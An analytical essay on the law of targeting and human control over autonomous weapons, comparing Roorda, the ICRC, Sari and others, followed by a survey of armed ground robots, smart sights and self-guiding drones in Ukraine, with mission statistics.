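Counterfire against artillery is harder to plan. Suppose an enemy howitzer that is not on any target list starts shelling a brigade. A radar tracks the shells in flight and traces them back to where they were fired. The brigade has to act quickly, because a self-propelled gun can drive away within minutes. Software such as Maven finds a friendly gun within range and drafts a fire command, which an officer approves, changes or rejects.

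NATO would treat this as dynamic targeting. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that the category includes targets that a staff knew about but had not located, targets it had identified but not chosen for attack, and targets that nobody expected. The howitzer could be any of these. If analysts already had a file on its battery, the officer would start with much more than the howitzer's location.

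When a target is found during an operation, the staff make the same checks as for a planned attack, but in less time. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, matches the steps of this shorter process to those of a planned attack. In the "fix" step, staff gather the information that target development would otherwise supply, and tracking ensures they are still looking at the same object. At the "target" step, one officer does what a validation board and the joint force commander would do separately in a planned attack. A single cell often carries out all these steps in quick succession. American doctrine acknowledges that staff may not describe targets found during an operation in the same detail before they attack.

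Software speeds up some of these tasks but not others. Suppose the staff have four minutes before the howitzer leaves, and used to spend three on calculations and one on judging the risk to civilians. If software cuts the calculations to 20 seconds, the officer could spend 3 minutes and 40 seconds on the judgement, or could keep to one minute and fire 2 minutes and 40 seconds sooner. Commanders will often want to fire sooner, because the howitzer is killing their soldiers. But the law requires all feasible precautions, and checking the drone video may be practicable with nearly four minutes available even if it was not with one.

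A dynamic strike also depends on earlier planning, because the software drafts the fire command from the commander's standing guidance. That guidance may call for twenty shells against a howitzer in the open. If the howitzer is beside a clinic instead, the officer has to notice that the guidance is unsuitable.

The people who carry out the attack may know very little about the target. Ekelhof notes that pilots on dynamic missions receive their instructions in flight, with only the information they need to hit the target, and sometimes do not know what kind of target it is. A gun crew that receives only a location and a number of rounds knows similarly little. Most of the responsibility for noticing a mistake therefore falls on the officer who approves the strike, and that officer has less help than the officers behind the F-16 mission.

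### Fire in contact

Suppose a patrol comes under fire from a farmhouse. NATO's targeting procedures do not apply to close combat, so nobody has to develop the farmhouse as a target, validate it or put it on a list. The patrol still uses what the targeting cycle and the wider planning produced. It has a mission and rules of engagement, and it may know of protected sites nearby or have been briefed on who lives in the area. But the patrol alone decides whether to attack, as Sari says of NATO's "combat engagement".

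The legal duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states once disagreed about whether this included ordinary soldiers. At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, Switzerland and Austria argued that only higher commands could realistically carry out the duty. Switzerland entered a reservation to the article in 1982 and withdrew it in 2005. Sari considers the wider reading, which includes ordinary soldiers, dominant today. The British military manual, for example, applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". Under the manual, the test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack is carried out. A soldier who chooses which window to shoot at clearly has some discretion, and arguably more than the F-16 pilot, even though the pilot drops a much larger weapon.

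The duty requires only what is feasible, which depends on the situation. A headquarters may be able to send a drone back for another look, but a patrol under fire may have time only to see where the shots are coming from. New Zealand's manual expressly includes the risk to the force of gathering more information as a factor in what is feasible. States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States asks for a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. In Sari's view, no single threshold fits every case, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause.

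| | Planned strike by an F-16 | Counterfire against a howitzer | Patrol under fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days to months of preparation | Minutes | Seconds |
| Information | Detailed file from several sources, parts of it possibly old | Fresh location from radar, some video, little on the surroundings | What the soldiers see and hear, plus their briefing |
| Who approves | Joint force commander approves the target, and the pilot may release without asking again | An officer with authority over engagements | The soldier or the immediate commander |
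| Legal advice | Lawyers help to develop and validate the target | A lawyer may be on call, and otherwise staff apply rules set earlier | Training and rules of engagement |
| Records | Target file, lists, tasking order, target package | Sensor data, fire command, any log of the approval | Radio traffic, later reports, video if there is any |

The records matter because whether someone broke the law depends on what they could reasonably have known at the time. An investigator can read the information that the planners of the F-16 strike had, but may have to reconstruct the firefight from the memories of people who were frightened at the time.

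### Roorda's case for control through planning

None of these three attacks involves an autonomous weapon. Suppose instead that an officer launches a munition to search an area for howitzers, and it finds and strikes one 30 minutes later. Nobody chose that particular howitzer or looked at it before the strike.

Roorda argues that people can still control such an attack. On his reading, international humanitarian law regulates the effects of an attack, not the abilities of a weapon. No rule requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. A person has to be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful while there is still time to influence the outcome. This depends on what that person knows about the present situation, how the weapon works, how the situation might change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is,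 and what the law and the orders require.

An officer who isn't satisfied has to keep planning or cancel. To reduce the uncertainty, Roorda writes, the officer could shrink the search area, shorten the mission, choose targets that look nothing like the civilian objects nearby, collect more intelligence, cordon off the area, warn civilians, or use a different weapon. Even a crude weapon may therefore be lawful in an empty desert. Paradoxically, he adds, commanders may place tighter limits on a more sophisticated weapon because they find it harder to predict.

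The F-16 mission supports part of this argument. The pilot does no legal analysis, yet few people would call the strike uncontrolled, because others did the analysis earlier. But they analysed one specific compound, whereas the officer who launches the munition has only approved a type of target, howitzers. Roorda himself says that when a target of this sort appears, staff must collect more information about it before they attack. If a munition finds the howitzer on its own, the only extra information is what its sensors pick up, and no person sees it. Planners can reduce the danger by choosing an area where anything shaped like a howitzer almost certainly is one, but this cannot replace a check by a person in places where the officer does not know what the munition will find.

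### Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise this weak point in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours limits on autonomous weapons. They trace the idea that people exercise control during planning to the Dutch government, and cite Roorda and Ekelhof in connection with it.

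They accept that planning may be enough for a military target whose existence and position are already known. They consider it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, especially if civilians live in the area. The conditions that justified the launch may disappear while the weapon is still circling. The state would then owe civilians a duty of care that nobody is in a position to carry out.

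Their alternative varies the amount of human control with the mission, the place and the weapon. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
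5. A program selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions at level 3 for planned attacks, and for dynamic attacks in a structured setting where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences such as the Phalanx gun. Level 5 would never be acceptable. The counterfire software is at level 2 if the officer sees several options and at level 3 if the officer sees only one. The munition that searches for howitzers is at level 5.

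This scheme is easier to apply than Roorda's, because someone can check whether a person approved each target more easily than whether a commander was reasonably satisfied about a whole area. Its weakness is that it treats very different level 5 weapons alike. A munition that looks for warship radars over open sea for ten minutes is probably less dangerous to civilians than a level 3 system in a city whose operator approves a new target every few seconds. (Whether operators can step in quickly enough is a separate problem.)

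### The Red Cross view of when an attack begins

Roorda relies on a decision at launch, and critics reply that the attack happens later. The law does not specify which moment counts as the attack. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, in offence or defence. That definition is clear enough for a rifle, but it leaves unclear when the attack takes place if a munition circles for half an hour before it strikes.

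The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon on a particular person or object it has selected as a separate attack, and considers that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that they cannot do so after activation because the weapon then works without human intervention. It also points to a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

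Whoever activates the weapon must therefore assess every strike that could occur, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The officer who launches the munition has to consider both the howitzers it is meant to find and anything else that might fit the profile. In one of the ICRC's examples, a user sets a weapon to attack military troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it. That attack would be indiscriminate even if the weapon hit only troop carriers.

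The ICRC adds that advance instructions are not enough, because attackers must keep their information up to date and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law may require attackers to use another available weapon if it would let a person intervene or leave time to warn civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that, among other limits, allows autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians, and that restricts the area and duration of each mission.

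Although the ICRC and Roorda reach different conclusions, both place the decisive judgement at or before launch, and both would limit the area, the duration and the type of target. But Roorda asks whether the expected effects are lawful, while the ICRC asks the user to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. No weapon could meet the ICRC's standard if it were taken literally, since even a rifle bullet can ricochet. The ICRC's reference to reasonably foreseeable changes makes the standard more realistic, but also leaves room to argue about what the user should have foreseen.

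According to Sari, some researchers have suggested that an attack instead starts when the system identifies a possible target, or when it selects one. On the narrowest view, each firing is a separate attack. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who notes that this view would in effect rule out autonomous weapons, because no person would be assessing the attack when it began.

### Sari's analysis of selecting and verifying

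Sari doubts that any single moment can matter this much. Like Ekelhof, he treats target selection as a long process, and an autonomous weapon performs only the last part of it. People choose a type of target, such as howitzers, and the weapon then selects a particular howitzer.

The duty to verify a target also has several parts, which Sari separates as follows:

- gathering information about the possible target
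- assessing whether the information is reliable
- deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the earlier steps concerned, which he calls individuation

In a planned attack, different people complete these parts at different stages, ending with positive identification just before the strike. Headquarters validates the target earlier, from a file, so validation cannot replace this final step. The British manual also requires staff to keep reviewing target lists. It gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out.

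Sari's main legal point is that the duty to verify concerns the particular object that someone is about to attack. Even if rocket launchers are obviously military objectives, verification must still establish that the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. When an officer sends a weapon to search for targets, there is no particular object yet. The officer therefore cannot complete the verification at activation, which is when the ICRC wants it done, and the weapon must do some of it afterwards.

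How much is left to the weapon depends on its design. Before launching the radar-hunting Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The weapon then only has to match a signal, which is what makes the object a target, and it strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match.

Sari's second example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets in images. In standard use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns by itself. It would classify objects by learned visual features, rank them, and track one until impact. These features are only indirect evidence that an object is a lawful target. A long tube on a tracked chassis may suggest a howitzer, but an excavator with its arm raised might look similar to the software. This weapon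 would do much more of the verification than a Harpy, with weaker evidence.

Sari argues that if software may never do any part of verification, no weapon that finds its own targets could be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept roughly that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would instead accept that a machine may make part of the legal assessment. He says nothing in the treaty reserves each step to a person. He cites Tim McFarland, who finds no explicit requirement that a human rather than software complete the steps of a targeting process, and William Boothby, who reads the article on precautions as "agnostic" about who or what performs them. People would remain responsible for the attack, as they are when they rely on a radar.

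The ICRC already allows machines to do technical tasks and reserves only the judgement that an attack is lawful for humans. It could therefore answer that a commander who establishes that every object matching a profile in a certain area will be an enemy radar has, in a sense, judged each of those radars in advance. This answer is strong for a Harpy over an area with no civilian ships or buildings, but weak for the second weapon in a farming district with excavators. Sari and the ICRC disagree about the law, but the first use is much easier to defend than the second under either position.

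Proportionality is more difficult because, in Sari's view, nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage before knowing which target the weapon has found and what is near it. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and needs a working link. It could make the comparison itself, which current software cannot do reliably. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects possible harm to civilians or their property, which would make it safer but much less useful. An enemy who knew this might park howitzers next to farmhouses, even though the law forbids using civilians as a shield.

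### How quickly a decision goes out of date

A simple model shows why the time between the last check and the strike matters. Suppose the area around a target is empty at the last check, and civilians then enter at random, on average twice an hour. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−2*t*).

| Time between last check and strike | Average number of arrivals | Chance of at least one arrival |
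|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 2 minutes | 0.07 | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| 2.5 hours | 5 | 99% |

The time in the last row is about as long as a Harpy can search, according to an account Sari quotes. If a munition may strike at any time during its mission, the officer has to consider the whole mission, not only the most likely moment of attack. This is why Roorda and the ICRC want to limit how long such weapons operate.

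Even when the gap is short, the risk to civilians adds up over many attacks. If a force carries out 100 separate attacks with a gap of 10 seconds each, the chance that a civilian enters the area during at least one of them is about 43 percent. The risk depends equally on how often people arrive. On a street where six people pass every minute, the chance over 10 seconds is 63 percent, the same as over half an hour in the original example. A patrol fighting in a town may therefore put civilians at high risk even when its information is very recent.

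The model leaves out a good deal:

- The area may not have been empty to begin with. If the last check missed a family in the cellar, a faster strike does not help them.
- Civilians do not arrive independently. A school may let out at noon, or a whole street may flee together after the first explosion.
- People also leave, and someone who enters the area may be too far from the target to come to any harm.
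- The target can change too. The howitzer may drive off, or its crew may surrender.
- A sensor or an operator may notice the arrival in time to stop the attack.
- Some harm to civilians can be lawful if it is not excessive, so the figures are not the chance of an unlawful attack.

The gap is also not consistently longer or shorter for planned attacks. The F-16 strike received the most careful review of the three cases, but it also had by far the longest gap if the last picture of the compound was a day old. Another look shortly before release would reduce the gap to minutes, even after weeks of planning.

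### Advance control directives

An advance control directive is a proposed document that would state what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and under what conditions it must stop. The people responsible would sign it before launch. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

For the munition that searches for howitzers, a directive might allow attacks on self-propelled howitzers within a marked area for 20 minutes. It might also require the munition to break off if it detects people on foot near the target, and name the officer who checked the area for civilians. Such a directive would make the decision that Roorda considers central much easier to examine later. Someone would also have to choose a time limit, and could use the model to roughly estimate the drawbacks of a longer one.

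However, a directive can contain only what the people who wrote it knew when they signed it. If the munition finds a howitzer in the nineteenth minute, nobody can learn from the directive whether a family has just driven up beside it. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while the officer who signs a directive accepts risks that fall mostly on other people.

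## Which autonomous functions are used in close combat today?

Machines now do some of the driving, aiming, tracking and steering in close combat, but in almost every documented case a person still picks the target. Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where drone surveillance of the front is so close that both armies try to keep soldiers out of the open. In the main types of system, people and machines divide the work as follows.

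| System | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Armed ground vehicle | Carries the weapon and sends back video | Drives, searches, aims and fires from a distance |
| Remote turret | Points the weapon and may calculate the trajectory | Finds the target and fires |
| Rifle sight that computes the aim | Measures the distance and shows where to aim | Picks the target, aims and fires |
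| Rifle sight that times the shot | Tracks the target and releases the shot when the barrel lines up | Picks the target and holds the trigger |
| Drone that searches buildings | Flies itself through rooms and maps them | Sets the area, watches the video and decides what to do |
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | Tracks the target and steers into it | Finds the target and orders the lock |

The ICRC would not count any of these as an autonomous weapon system, as long as a person actually chooses each target. A small software change can allow an attack drone to strike targets that no person has chosen.

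### Armed ground vehicles and remote turrets

An armed uncrewed ground vehicle is usually a small wheeled or tracked platform carrying a gun, a grenade launcher or an explosive charge. Unless the vehicle is fully autonomous, operators still control some or all of its functions, according to the *Uncrewed Ground Systems Primer* (2023) from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

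The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes two of the better-known combat robots. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, the Droid TW 12.7 has a heavy machine gun with 300 rounds in a remotely controlled turret and costs $26,000 to $29,000. The Droid NW 40 carries an automatic grenade launcher instead.

Another Ukrainian company, Frontline Robotics, makes the Buria, a turret for a grenade launcher. Troops first used it in fixed, hidden positions and now also mount it on ground robots. A News Anyway article says that these robots drive autonomously towards Russian positions, but it also quotes Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics as saying that two operators drive the vehicle remotely from 20, 40 or 50 kilometres away. The article adds that the Buria can "operate autonomously" for up to 48 hours, which probably refers to how long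 it can run without servicing. The turret can also store data on up to 256 targets, but this does not show that its software chooses among them.

Ukrainian units are also testing a cheaper turret with two Kalashnikov rifles side by side, mounted on a four-wheeled vehicle. *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026), which relays a statement by Ukraine's defence ministry, mentions confirmed successes by a special operations unit against "sleeper" drones, which lie in ambush. It does not mention any software that selects targets.

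### The vehicle that held a position for 45 days

In the summer of 2025, according to Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, a single Droid TW 12.7 ground robot held a position for 45 days in place of infantry. It belonged to NC13, a ground-robot company of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a corps spokesperson said that the robot defended a key intersection under constant attack, with its operator about 10 kilometres away. That distance kept the operator, unlike the vehicle, out of the enemy's direct-fire range.

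The operator relied on a drone, not the vehicle's own cameras, to watch the area continuously and supply target data, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The vehicle needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026), or about 22 times in 45 days. It isn't clear whether soldiers went out to the vehicle or the operator drove it back, which would have left the position temporarily empty. A heavy machine gun can fire 300 rounds in 30 to 40 seconds, so between reloads the vehicle could stop small groups with short bursts but probably not a long assault.

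Every account of the episode traces back to the corps, to NC13's commander Mykola Zinkevych, or to the manufacturer, all of whom had reason to advertise it. The accounts differ slightly. The earliest, from Zinkevych's interview with DevDroid, refers to "deployments" that lasted a month and a half, while the corps later claimed 45 consecutive days, according to Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*. The corps released a video, but it is too short to show how long the defence lasted or how many attacks the vehicle faced.

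None of them claims that the gun fired by itself, and the corps said that operators controlled the robot from a shelter. But OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that an AI system directly engaged the Russian troops. The entry calls the vehicle an AI system because of its autonomous navigation and remote piloting, neither of which would let the gun choose a target.

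### Attacks by ground robots, 2024 to 2026

Ukrainian forces have attacked with ground robots since at least December 2024, when they used only uncrewed systems against Russian positions near Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region. According to Red Diamond (2025), a US Army publication, planning began in July and covered maintenance, training, electronic warfare, terrain and the use of AI to support targeting. The five months of preparation made the operation much closer to a deliberate attack than to fire in contact.

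In the summer of 2025, also in the Kharkiv region, NC13 sent several small vehicles towards a trench, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb, one vehicle drove in and exploded, and two Russian soldiers surrendered. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes the vehicles as remotely controlled. In April 2026, President Zelensky publicised this as the first capture of a Russian position by uncrewed systems alone. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko call the claim hard to corroborate in their CNN report *‘Robots don’t bleed’*.

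The machine-gun attacks of summer 2026 used ground robots and aerial drones together. In July, Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment released video of ground robots firing heavy machine guns while aerial drones scouted, directed the fire and attacked. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, a Romanian report based on the Moscow Times, says the commander of the regiment's drone battalion stated that all the ground robots returned and that an aerial drone hit a Russian soldier who had tried to shelter in a building. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack north of Dobropillya in which the operators of three aerial drones and two machine-gun robots killed a five-man infiltration squad. The two reports may describe the same action, though Antena 3 mentions robots in the Orikhiv sector, which is in a different region. Noone also reports that Ukraine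 dropped an armed robot onto the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July, but the outcome is unclear.

The largest reported attack became public in November 2026, although a Ukrainian website, drawing on Russian material, dates it to 28 October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) gives the Russian account, in which 28 ground robots advanced on positions near Lyman:

- 18 carried two disposable anti-tank launchers each
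- 2 carried automatic grenade launchers
- 8 carried explosive charges to detonate along with the vehicle

Each anti-tank launcher fires once, so those 18 vehicles had 36 shots in total. If each of the 28 vehicles needed its own operator, the attack would have taken 28 people, plus any drone crews.

Russian sources say that reconnaissance spotted the vehicles on the way and that drones then stopped them, some by crashing into them and some by dropping munitions. Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* adds, also from Russian sources, that the robots had no air cover. This explanation is plausible, because the 3rd Army Corps said that it had used electronic warfare to limit Russian drones during the advance in an earlier operation in the same sector. If the Russian account is correct, the attack failed because slow vehicles in the open had too little protection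 from drones, and better target recognition would not have saved them. But the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, so the number of robots, the cause of the failure and even the failure itself rest only on Russian claims.

### What the mission counts measure

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes monthly totals for ground-robot missions. The figures below come mainly from *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (UNITED24 Media), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) and *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). The unit counts for January and May come from News Anyway.

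| Month | Missions | Units using ground robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 | 67 | about 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 | not given | |
| October 2026 | 31,398 | not given | |

Between January and May, missions rose by 87 percent and the number of units by 97 percent, so the growth came from more units taking part rather than from more missions per unit.

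Some of it may also reflect better record-keeping. Units log their missions in DELTA, the military's digital system for tracking the battlefield. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) explains that the software awards points after someone verifies the result, and units can spend these points on equipment. This gives units a reason to record trips they might once have left out. The early records are inconsistent, since the defence minister spoke of 2,000 missions in the six months before December 2025, but the ministry counted more than 2,900 in November alone.

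Nearly all of these missions are for transport. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) describes all 31,398 of the October missions as logistics or evacuation. UNITED24 Media reports only dozens of assault missions so far. Even 100 would be less than 0.1 percent of the 111,377 missions from January to August. The BBC reported in November 2025 that robots delivered up to 90 percent of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk, according to Kirichenko. Their share of medical evacuations has so far been much smaller, at most 0.3 percent according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

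News reports have sometimes described supply runs as attacks. Deccan Herald says the 9,000 missions of March 2026 were carried out by vehicles with explosives, machine guns or other weapons, but the ministry called them "combat and logistics" missions, according to Ukrinform's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). Reports also differ on the total for the first quarter. Ukrinform gives about 24,500, while Levytska (2026), in *Number of ground drone missions on battlefield rose to 9,000 in March*, gives about 21,500, also from the ministry. The monthly figures add up to 24,543, so the higher total is probably correct.

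Russia also uses ground robots, and the evidence for its losses is no firmer. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but the General Staff's tally for the whole period since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts must use different methods, and perhaps the larger one includes robots that were hit but not destroyed.

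### The RUSI study of 2023 and events since

Before most of this happened, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (Hinton, 2023), a sceptical study of ground robots. Hinton, a serving British officer, consulted practitioners and analysts, visited military exercises and reviewed the literature, focusing on light infantry in the British and American armies. He concluded that close combat on foot would "remain the realm of humans" because it has too many variables for a machine to manage and the machines are too vulnerable. He expected armed robots to do better at providing pre-planned supporting fire and at static defence. The study recommended using them in rear areas and at a distance from the enemy.

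Terrain was the first difficulty for self-driving vehicles. Hinton cites a trial in which a wheeled vehicle could drive itself effectively over unstructured ground at up to 2.8 metres per second (about 10 kilometres an hour). Ordinary features can confuse the sensors, which may not distinguish a shallow puddle from a deep hole filled with water.

The best evidence of progress since then is a supply run in October 2026 by Ukraine's Lava regiment, in which a vehicle drove itself over 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route. *93% of route without operator*, which relays the regiment's account, explains how this worked:

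1. Another ground vehicle travelled the route first and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.
2. Software turned the scan into a three-dimensional model.
3. The supply vehicle followed the model, while its cameras looked for the road, its edges and any obstacles.
4. An operator watched, could correct the route or the speed, and took over for 1.4 kilometres.

UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports the same trip as nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention, omitting the 1.4 kilometres. The trip was also a supply run, not an attack. The need to scan the route beforehand suggests Hinton was largely right about terrain, since troops storming an unfamiliar trench can't send a survey vehicle through it first. Noone reports that even the latest machine vision has trouble with the churned-up ground between the front lines.

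Operators can drive robots from much further away than Hinton expected. The THeMIS, one of the more advanced vehicles of 2023, could be controlled by line-of-sight radio from up to 1,500 metres away. The operator of the 45-day robot was about 10 kilometres away, and Rozhkov's operators sit up to 50 kilometres back. Starlink satellite internet accounts for much of the difference, according to Noone. In November 2025, a robot brought a wounded soldier out of an occupied settlement on a 64-kilometre mission that took just under six hours, Adevărul reports. But this range depends on one company's satellites, and Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, told Noone that Russia is working with China to find ways to block them.

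Maintenance is still a heavy burden. Hinton observed that a robot has no crew aboard to put a track back on, as a tank does, and that the THeMIS ran for only an hour and a half on its battery. Newer machines last longer, but Deccan Herald reports that most last about 24 hours at the front before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them. Even when a robot clears a trench, soldiers need to follow to hold the ground or change the batteries. According to UNIAN, one Ukrainian platoon commander spoke of three or four vehicles lost in a week.

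The robots now work farther forward than Hinton foresaw. He advised armies to keep them back, partly because they were slow, scarce and easy to hit. Ukraine sends them forward anyway, because drones make the trip very dangerous for soldiers and many of the vehicles are cheap enough to lose.

Hinton found that some experiments needed three soldiers to manage one vehicle. At an American exercise in 2022, an officer said that junior soldiers were quickly overwhelmed when they tried to run uncrewed systems from a tablet in the back of a moving armoured vehicle. Ukrainian operators usually work from a shelter, which presumably helps, but the Buria still needs two operators. Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* reports that driving a robot demands hours of concentration and that a single mistake can end the mission. The Lava regiment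 wants one person to supervise several vehicles but had not achieved this by October.

Hinton's conclusion about close combat needs some revision. Machines have taken part in assaults and, if the corps is right, one held a position for six weeks. But people operated them, usually in pre-planned attacks or static defence, the roles Hinton thought most suitable. Kirichenko notes that soldiers are still needed to clear and hold ground when small Russian groups get into a town. In the CNN report, Tollast similarly likens ground robots without infantry to tanks without infantry. NC13's own aim for 2026 was to replace only a third of the infantry.

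### Sights that compute the aim or time the shot

Aiming aids automate a narrower task and are easier to make reliable. The Buria's ballistic calculator works out how high to point the launcher, which matters because grenades fly slowly. Ignoring air resistance, a grenade fired at 240 metres per second, a typical speed for this kind, must be launched about 5.4 degrees above the horizontal to travel 1,100 metres, and takes 4.6 seconds to arrive. Lowering the launcher by half a degree would make the grenade land about 100 metres short. Software can do this calculation far better than a tired soldier can, but a person walking can move about seven metres before the grenade lands, and the calculation does not establish whether that person is a lawful target.

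Some rifle sights do the same for bullets. The US Army's XM157 measures the distance with a laser and shows the soldier a corrected aiming point. Others also time the shot. The SMASH sights of the Israeli company Smart Shooter are the best-known example, and British and American forces have bought them mainly to shoot down small drones. In general terms, such a sight works like this:

1. The soldier points the rifle, and a camera in the sight shows the scene.
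2. The soldier marks an object, and the software locks on to it.
3. The software tracks the object, estimates its distance and movement, and calculates where the barrel must point for the bullet to meet it.
4. The soldier squeezes the trigger and keeps it pressed.
5. The sight holds the shot back until the barrel swings through the right point, and then lets the rifle fire.

The machine controls the exact moment of the shot, but it fires only at a target the soldier has marked and only while the soldier holds the trigger. The soldier still selects the target, although a more accurate rifle makes a mistaken choice more likely to be fatal.

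### Drones that search buildings

Small drones can search a house before soldiers enter. The American company Shield AI makes one called Nova, which explores and maps a building without satellite navigation or a pilot. It avoids walls, moves from room to room and sends back video. Nova is unarmed, and its autonomy is limited to flying and mapping. Soldiers interpret the video and decide whether to go in.

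Lanius, a drone from the Israeli company Elbit, combines a search of this kind with an explosive charge. Elbit has advertised software that classifies the people it finds as armed or unarmed, with an operator who must approve any attack. Without that approval step, Lanius would be an autonomous weapon rather than a decision-support tool. The classification claim is Elbit's own, and a successful demonstration in an uncluttered building would not show how well the software handles dust, darkness or a person holding a harmless object such as a broom.

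### Attack drones that guide themselves over the last stretch

Many small attack drones have a pilot who steers by a live video picture. The radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings or comes close to an enemy jammer. Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. The details differ between products, but the basic sequence is much the same:

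1. The pilot flies towards the area and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot places a box around it and orders the drone to lock on.
3. The software stores what the inside of the box looks like.
4. In each new video frame, it searches for the patch that best matches the stored one and measures how far that patch is from the centre of the picture.
5. The flight controller turns the drone to reduce the distance, and the drone repeats this many times a second until impact.

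A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and loses its link 400 metres from the target spends 20 seconds beyond anyone's control. If the target disappears behind a wall in that time, the software might break off the attack or continue towards the last known position. If it instead finds and attacks another object of the same type, the drone has selected a target itself, which brings it within the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

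Drones can resist jamming without autonomy. Russia increasingly uses drones controlled through a long trailing optical fibre, according to Kirichenko. A jammer cannot block the signal in the fibre, so the pilot can keep control until impact unless the fibre breaks.

### Has a machine selected a person without help?

Apart from mines, there is no well-confirmed public case of a weapon that selected and attacked a person by itself in close combat. The best-known claim concerns Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 munition, to hunt down retreating fighters, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 was in an autonomous mode at the time, or identify anyone it had killed.

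Claims from Ukraine also come with little evidence. In 2023 the developers of the Ukrainian drone Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that it had carried out attacks without human involvement on a small scale, but the targets were mainly vehicles. Noone writes that full autonomy is increasingly common among aerial drones on both sides, but does not describe a case or distinguish navigation from the choice of target. According to UNIAN, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI can automate "part of the chain of engagement" and that total autonomy is not the goal. Zinkevych told CNN that a human must always make the final decision, and he asked how anyone could be sure that an AI would tell a friend from an enemy.

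Current recognition software gives some reason for that doubt. Hinton cites one study in which software detected vehicles 2,000 to 5,000 metres away in more than 97 percent of cases. Vehicles are large and have distinctive shapes, whereas soldiers in ruins may be half hidden, and both sides may wear similar kit. He also describes an experiment with a plastic turtle that a computer mistook for a rifle from every angle. He thinks such tricks would be harder to use against several sensors in a real battle.

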